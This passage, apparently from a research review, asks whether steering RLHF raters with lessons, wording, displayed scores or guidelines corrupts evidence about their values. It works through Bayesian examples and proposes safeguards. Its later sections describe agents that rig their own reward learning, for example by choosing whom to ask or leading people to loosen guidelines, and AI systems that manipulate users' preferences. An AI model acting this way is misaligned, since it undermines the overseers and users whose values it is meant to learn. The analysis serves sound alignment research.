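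People don't seem to choose the message by calculating what they will gain. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool had participants train an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. Some participants would make those offers themselves, so accepting unfair offers could earn them money now and teach the AI to accept their own unfair offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation.

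The follow-up session in the 2024 paper produced the most relevant result for designers who want to influence raters. The researchers invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session still behaved as they had then. If they had only been adapting their answers to the purpose of the first session, they should now have behaved like the control group.

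Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Some people may instead have doubted that the training was over, wanted to be consistent with what they did before, or thought more carefully about fairness and changed their minds. Only the last of these is a change in values. But the result shows that an elicitation can keep affecting behaviour after it has served its purpose. Nobody has tested whether lessons on partial return or regret have a similar lasting effect.

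The effect also depends on whether people take in the information. In *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but chose not to read how it would use them, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. In the first of the paper's two experiments, people decided whether to read it, so the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Raters of chatbot responses usually know they are training an AI, but they may differ in how much they think about it. If so, one data set could mix private tastes with attempts to teach, and researchers couldn't tell them apart from the recorded choices alone.

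### A before-and-after experiment

A direct test would measure raters' own values, collect preferences under different interventions and then measure the values again. It needs a task whose outcome people already care about and disagree on. Videos of a household robot would work, because some people would accept a slower robot to avoid spills and others wouldn't. The researchers must not tell raters how much a spill should matter.

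1. Participants say how much extra time they would accept to avoid a spill, and compare pairs of clips that start and end in the same situation. Partial return and regret predict the same choices for these pairs, so the answers should depend on values and not on the rule. Repeating some questions a few days later would show how stable the answers are without any intervention.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to a lesson on partial return, a lesson on regret, a reworded question or a control group. The control group should get a lesson of the same length on something irrelevant, so that practice and tiredness don't explain the results. Everyone then compares the same new pairs.
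3. Several weeks later, participants answer neutral questions like those in the first step, about a different robot and with no mention of the rule. The researchers tell them that these answers won't train anything.

Some participants in every group should skip the first measurement. If people form their preferences while answering, that measurement could create the values it is supposed to record, and they might then defend their answers against the lesson. Comparing them with the participants who skipped it would show whether this happens.

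If the interventions change only how people express their values, the groups should make different choices in the second step but give similar answers later. A learner that uses each group's target preference model should also infer roughly the same trade-off between time and spills for every group. If people have come to care less about spills after learning to ignore what happens next, the partial-return group's later answers should differ from the control group's. If the trade-off shifts during the second step but returns to normal weeks later, the intervention probably changed which considerations people had in mind. If the control group's answers drift as much as the other groups' do, people may not have had a settled trade-off to begin with.

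Such a study would need more than the nine or ten people per group in the delivery experiments on lessons and wording, partly because it would test the claim that nothing changed. Failing to find a significant difference with so few people would be very weak evidence for that claim. Suppose the first and last measurements have a correlation of 0.7 and there is no real shift. The researchers would then need about 100 people per group to complete all three steps for an 80% chance of ruling out a shift of more than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

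## Arguments over whether steering raters corrupts the evidence about their values

Until someone runs such a before-and-after experiment, the case for or against steering raters rests largely on argument. Much of the disagreement is about what a rater's answer is for. People who think a lesson or guideline removes a known distortion see it as harmless, while those who think the distortion was the rater's opinion find it alarming.

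### Calibrating an instrument

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend steering as a way to make raters' answers interpretable. If the learner has the wrong model of how raters choose, it will also get their values wrong, as when it assigned a coin a value of −1. Teaching raters a rule is then like asking weather stations to report in Celsius, which makes the readings comparable without changing the temperature. On this view, an untrained answer is no more authentic, because it reflects the same values in an unknown unit.

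To check whether training helps people express their values accurately, researchers need to know those values already. In the delivery experiments they did, because they had taught participants the rewards. Nobody has such a reference for how much people mind a household robot spilling a drink, so training that made them mind less could be mistaken for training that worked.

Defenders can reply that people calibrate instruments on known quantities before measuring unknown ones. The lesson on partial return carried over to the spaceship task, but the researchers supplied the values there too, so the result doesn't show how the lesson affects people's own values.

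### Contaminating the evidence

Critics can answer that steering may destroy the evidence a designer wanted to collect. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a school yard, which saves time worth 2 points. A rater compares a clip of the shortcut with a clip of the robot going round the yard. Both clips start and end in the same places, so partial return and regret predict the same choice. The rater either minds robots in school yards, which takes 5 points off the shortcut, or doesn't mind them, and the learner initially gives the two possibilities equal probability.

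If she minds, the shortcut is worth $2 - 5 = -3$ to her, and under the logistic rule she refuses it 95% of the time. If she doesn't mind, she refuses it 12% of the time. A refusal therefore gives

$$P(\text{minds} \mid \text{refuses}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.89.$$

If she chooses the shortcut, the probability that she minds falls to 0.05.

Now suppose the screen shows a score that counts only time, and the instructions tell her to pick the higher score. She takes the shortcut whether or not she minds it. A learner that accounts for the instruction can infer nothing about her from this choice, so its probability that she minds stays at 0.5. The data still look better, because the steered answers always match the displayed score, while free answers would match it only 46% of the time. A learner that doesn't account for the instruction treats her choice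 as her own opinion and assigns a 95% probability to her not minding.

Real raters don't obey so completely. Suppose a quarter of them ignore the instruction and judge for themselves, and the learner knows this proportion but not who they are. A refusal still raises the probability to 0.89, since only people using their own judgment refuse. But refusals are now rare, and choosing the shortcut lowers the probability only to 0.44. On average, an answer supplies 0.08 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question, compared with 0.60 bits from a free answer. If the designer then removes raters who disagree with the screen, as a quality check might, the answers supply no information at all.

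The example shows a problem only with instructions that ignore what the rater cares about. A lesson could instead tell her to add up everything she minds within the clip. The 5 points would then stay in her sum, and a refusal would be as informative as before. Critics can still point out that such lessons usually list what counts. Someone who has just practised adding up time, fuel and damage may leave out the school yard because nobody mentioned it.

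### No neutral question

Both arguments assume that the rater had a view about school yards before anyone asked. If people often form preferences while answering, a plain question also influences the result. The rater may think of the children only if the clip shows some. Ghafouri and colleagues describe human values in many areas as changing and partly formed by being asked about them. A designer who accepts this can't avoid influencing raters and should concentrate on asking well.

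The calibration argument then has its own problem, because there may be no settled reward function for the rule to convert. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this position when they say that RLHF judgments are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

Critics of this view worry that if every question influences the answer, a company could choose the wording that produces the answers it wants and call the influence unavoidable. But some questions influence people more than others, and designers can measure part of the difference. They could ask people who disagree about robots in school yards to write several versions of the question. If 60 to 65% of raters refuse the shortcut under each of three versions but 15% refuse it under a fourth, anyone who wants to use the fourth should have to explain why. Comparing versions shows how much a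 conclusion depends on the wording, though it doesn't identify a true preference.

### Stating a policy

A developer can also deny that it was trying to measure raters' values. The robot's owner may have decided that robots must stay out of school yards and hired raters to apply that decision to thousands of clips. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which need labels that follow their content policies in order to train moderation systems. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences", in a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

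When raters only extend the designers' judgment in this way, the designers can overrule them. The school-yard argument is not an objection to this practice, because nobody should read the raters' answers as evidence of what they value.

The problem arises when the developer describes the same data differently in public, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls misattribution. A company that credits its system's behaviour to human feedback can seem to share responsibility with the raters, even though it wrote the instructions and corrected the answers. Guidelines also leave many cases to raters' discretion, so raters' values enter the data even when nobody meant to collect them. Buyl and colleagues warn that the result may be "alignment-washing", which creates a false impression of ethical compliance.

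Honest labelling would answer part of this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable procedure for each. For the robot, the company could decide which places are off limits, safety experts could judge whether a clip shows a near miss, and a representative sample of residents could say how long a delivery may take. Only the residents would then need to answer without being influenced by the company's opinion.

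### Changing the rule or replacing the values

The school-yard example suggests testing any intervention by asking what would happen if it worked perfectly on two raters with different values. If they would still give different answers where their values conflict, the intervention changes only how values become choices. If they would answer alike, some other quantity has replaced their values.

In symbols, let $c$ be the choice, $r$ the rater's own reward function and $e$ the elicitation. The learner relies on $P(c \mid r, e)$, the probability of the choice given both. Changing the rule alters the form of this function but leaves $r$ in it. Replacing the values gives

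$$P(c \mid r, e) = P(c \mid q, e),$$

where $q$ is a quantity that somebody else supplied, such as a displayed score. The choice then provides no evidence about $r$.

Every kind of intervention can fall on either side:

| Intervention | Raters still use their own values | Another quantity replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A longer clip, or true facts about the outcome | A score from the designer's formula or the learner's estimate |
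| Training | A lesson on adding up whatever the rater cares about in the clip | A lesson on adding up points from a fixed table |
| Wording | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | "Which path has the highest score so far?" |
| Guidelines | A request to give a personal opinion and ignore the order on screen | A rule that ranks accuracy above friendliness |

The lessons in the delivery experiments belong on the right because raters could answer from a table of points. The same lessons would move to the left if raters were judging a real robot without a table. The displayed scores also belong on the right, although participants could ignore them.

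Guidelines replace some of a rater's values but still depend on her knowledge. If she must rank accuracy first, her answers show which response she believes is accurate, but not how much accuracy matters to her. Developers can use such answers as evidence about the responses while acknowledging that they provide little evidence about the raters.

### Rigged learning processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal criterion for a corrupted learning process. It studies an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, and so may be able to push the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

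Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. A banker's rewards are easier to earn, at 10 compared with 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Such a process is riggable. It is unriggable if the agent's behaviour makes no difference to the expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[\bar R(h)\big] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi.$$

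Here $h$ is the complete record of what the agent did and observed, and $\bar R(h)$ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability after $h$. The condition must hold from every point in the record onwards.

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever she says, the child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. In a grid version where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid asking either parent and went straight for the banker's money while still formally undecided.

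Being unriggable isn't enough. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The expected result is then the same whomever the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, under which a process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's experience merely helps it find out those facts:

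$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one simply reveals their shared answer, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Neither definition directly covers a designer who gives raters a lesson before training begins, because $\pi$ is the agent's policy and the agent had no part in the lesson. A process can also pass the test and still produce bad data. If every rater takes the school-yard shortcut because the instructions say so, the process is uninfluenceable, since nothing the agent does can change the learned reward, but the data can't show who minds the shortcut.

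The definition of rigging becomes more helpful if we put the designer's choice of elicitation in the place of the agent's policy. We can then ask whether the average conclusion depends on how the designer asks:

| Case | Average probability that she minds, free question | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| The learner knows about the instruction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The learner treats every answer as free | 0.50 | 0.05 |
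| A lesson persuades half of those who mind to stop minding, and the learner measures their new values correctly | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the free case, refusals and acceptances average out to the starting probability: $0.54 \times 0.89 + 0.46 \times 0.05 \approx 0.50$. If the learner's model accounts for the instruction, steering wastes the rater's answer but doesn't bias the conclusion. Otherwise, the designer can unintentionally bias the result. Designers who steer raters should therefore at least record how they do it and give the learner a model that accounts for it.

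In the last case the learner makes no mistake about the raters, but the designer has changed what it learns by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem when an AI system does the influencing. In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change he never wants to see conspiracy material, and afterwards he always wants to see it. No policy is best by both his earlier and later preferences, a problem they call normative ambiguity. They also show that influence with the same mathematical description can seem welcome in a different story. A formula that records only people's values before and after a lesson therefore can't distinguish education from manipulation.

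Armstrong and colleagues' original definitions do apply when the agent can affect the steering, as it can if the screen shows the learner's current estimate or if the designer revises the guidelines in response to what the agent does. An agent that gets more reward under looser guidelines could then learn behaviour that leads people to loosen them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Deciding everything in advance would avoid this, but designers often discover what is wrong with a guideline only by seeing what it produces.

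### Why a good fit stops being a test

Researchers normally test a preference model by checking how well it predicts people's choices. For example, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts untrained raters' choices better than partial return does, which is evidence about how people judge. But once a designer has taught raters to follow a model, a good fit shows only that they learned it.

In the first training experiment, the two trained groups were taught different models and matched their target models about equally often. If this were evidence about how people naturally judge, it would support two conflicting theories equally.

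The problem also affects data that wasn't collected to study steering. For example, Christiano and colleagues instructed their contractors to judge only the clip. If researchers compared preference models on those contractors' choices, the instructions would give partial return an advantage. Testing the winning model on held-out choices wouldn't remove this advantage, because the contractors made those choices under the same instructions.

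Steering also hides errors in the list of values. In the school-yard example, a reward function that counts only time predicts every steered answer, so collecting more of them would never reveal the missing 5 points. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that training harder on flawed measurements produces a model "fit more tightly to our measurement error".

A designer can still learn from answers that don't fit the model, since a trained rater who breaks the rule they were taught has either made a mistake or objected to the rule. To test the learned reward itself, the designer needs evidence that the steering didn't affect, such as a task with known rewards, answers from untrained raters, or the opinions of people who later use the system.

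### What raters agree to

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected their data with approval from an ethics board, and little was at stake in a game about delivery vans. Commercial raters' judgments, however, can affect millions of people. These raters may consent to being paid to apply a company's rule without consenting to have the result described as their own preference.

Some interventions are easier for raters to notice than others. People know when they are taking a lesson and can see a number on a screen, but they can't know that a designer rejected two other versions of a question because those produced less convenient answers. Steering by wording is therefore the easiest to conceal, and a company that relies on it has the most reason to disclose it, because raters can't object to something they don't know about. Disclosure may change the answers, since people who know that they are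 training an AI sometimes choose differently, but the designer can measure that effect.

Instructions that tell raters to override their own judgment, as the lesson on partial return often did, may also keep them from reporting dangers they notice. Suppose a clip ends just as a robot turns towards a child, and the rule requires the rater to ignore what will probably happen next. The designer may have a good technical reason for the rule, but a rater who sees the danger ought to have some way to report it.

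*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes such conflicts in the workplace. It draws on fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and people at a firm that uses labelled images. The annotators in Buenos Aires came mainly from very poor neighbourhoods and earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. Those in Sofia were refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

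For one project in Sofia, a client emailed annotators a list of categories for sorting photographed faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The annotators found the work easy and raised no questions. Their company's founder said that when they were unsure, "we usually obey everything that they [the clients] say". An annotator in Buenos Aires was certain of her interpretation until a client corrected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along. Miceli and colleagues argue that workers came to see the client's categories as self-evident, and that even those who disagreed would accept the right of "the one who is paying" to decide.

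This evidence comes from image labelling in 2019, at companies the researchers chose partly because their hierarchies were easy to see. It can't show how often raters of chatbots suppress an opinion. A language barrier also hampered several of the interviews in Sofia. Miceli and colleagues object to standards that serve only profit, but they don't claim that standards are harmful in themselves. They found that annotators often felt overwhelmed without clear instructions.

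Removing the guidelines may not protect raters from steering, because paid raters may still follow the instructions they imagine the client would give. In one project, a prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to sort vehicles at a petrol station and left the categories to them, so the team tried to guess what the client would value. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, describes a similar pattern called "performative alignment", in which workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants.

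### People who never rate

Even a freely given answer is evidence only about the person who gave it. The children in the school yard don't rate the robot, and their parents probably don't either. If only 10% of raters minded the shortcut, free answers would favour it 80% of the time, and the learner would infer that it is better by about 1.4 points, however strongly the parents objected.

Steering could help here. If the school helped write a guideline that put the yard off limits, raters who didn't care about the yard would still give answers that respected the parents' wishes. The objection that the guideline hides the raters' values would be true but irrelevant, because the raters weren't the people with the most at stake.

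It then matters who has the authority to write the rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes one arrangement in which the raters themselves have it, as a randomly chosen, representative group that acts like a small legislature. This arrangement can't be combined with extension, because a developer who selects raters for agreement, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they differ has removed the independence that would give their decision any authority.

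A developer can instead let a representative body write the principles and have others apply them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* discusses this in connection with Collective Constitutional AI, where an outside group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Human raters could apply them instead, and training those raters strictly would then help carry out the group's decision. The group would still need to hear from people outside it who bear the risks.

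### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to let raters record an objection beside the answer the rule requires. In the school-yard case, the rater would choose the shortcut as instructed and tick a box to say she would have chosen differently. Suppose 60% of raters who mind would tick the box, and 5% of the others would tick it by mistake. A tick raises the probability that she minds from 0.5 to 0.92, and an empty box lowers it to 0.30. The designer gets an answer that fits the model and recovers much of the information lost because of the instruction.

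This works only if raters can object without being penalised. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) reports that annotation firms penalise variation and count errors, so annotators hesitate over ambiguous cases, where their input would be most valuable. If fear of a bad score cut the share of objectors from 60% to 6%, a tick would raise the probability only to 0.55. The company would have to keep objections out of performance scores and tell raters so. Some people still won't object because nothing seems wrong to them, as with the annotators who sorted faces by ethnicity.

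Designers can also use a comparison group to estimate what raters would have said if nobody had steered them. They give a random share of raters an ordinary question and no lesson, then compare their answers with everyone else's. Researchers can check their preference models against the unsteered answers, which restores the test of fit. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent should pursue the reward people would have specified if nobody had switched it on.

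A difference between the groups doesn't prove contamination, since the lesson was meant to change people's choices. The designer should look mainly at pairs with the same start and end, where a change of rule alone would make no difference. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 independent answers per group, which a large rating operation could collect. The comparison group is also influenced if its members are guessing what the company wants.

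Publishing the guidelines lets outsiders see which standard raters applied. Röttger and colleagues see this as an advantage of written instructions, because vague ones hide the beliefs that went into the labels. But outsiders still depend on the company to publish them. The 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) argues that people who oversee high-risk AI systems should know both the instructions and the working conditions behind the training data. Miceli and colleagues would also record whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the categories and who settled disputes. Without the record of disputes, readers would not know how the company interpreted its rules in hard cases.

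The designer can also tell raters what their answers will teach the system and ask whether they stand by them. A rater who has followed the displayed score may not realise that she is teaching robots to cross school yards. Such reflection can change people's judgments. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators considered how their social position affected their view of fairness, and some revised their ratings. Others found the exercise emotionally demanding and did less of it, so a designer who relied on reflection might hear mostly from people who found it less demanding.

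People's approval after a lesson is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lesson that changes their values can also produce their approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries instead, and she ends up happy with a poor diet. She endorses this outcome, though it would have horrified her before. Similarly, the annotator who decided that her client had been right may have learned something, or she may have deferred to the client because the client was paying her.

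A stricter standard would require raters to approve of the lesson both before and after taking it, and would use a reversed rule to check whether they are just obeying. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for AI systems that influence people, and found that those that avoided harmful influence were often so cautious that they allowed only inaction. Such caution would severely limit an assistant, but it is less of a problem for a designer collecting preferences, who can leave out a lesson that raters reject and change the learner's model instead.
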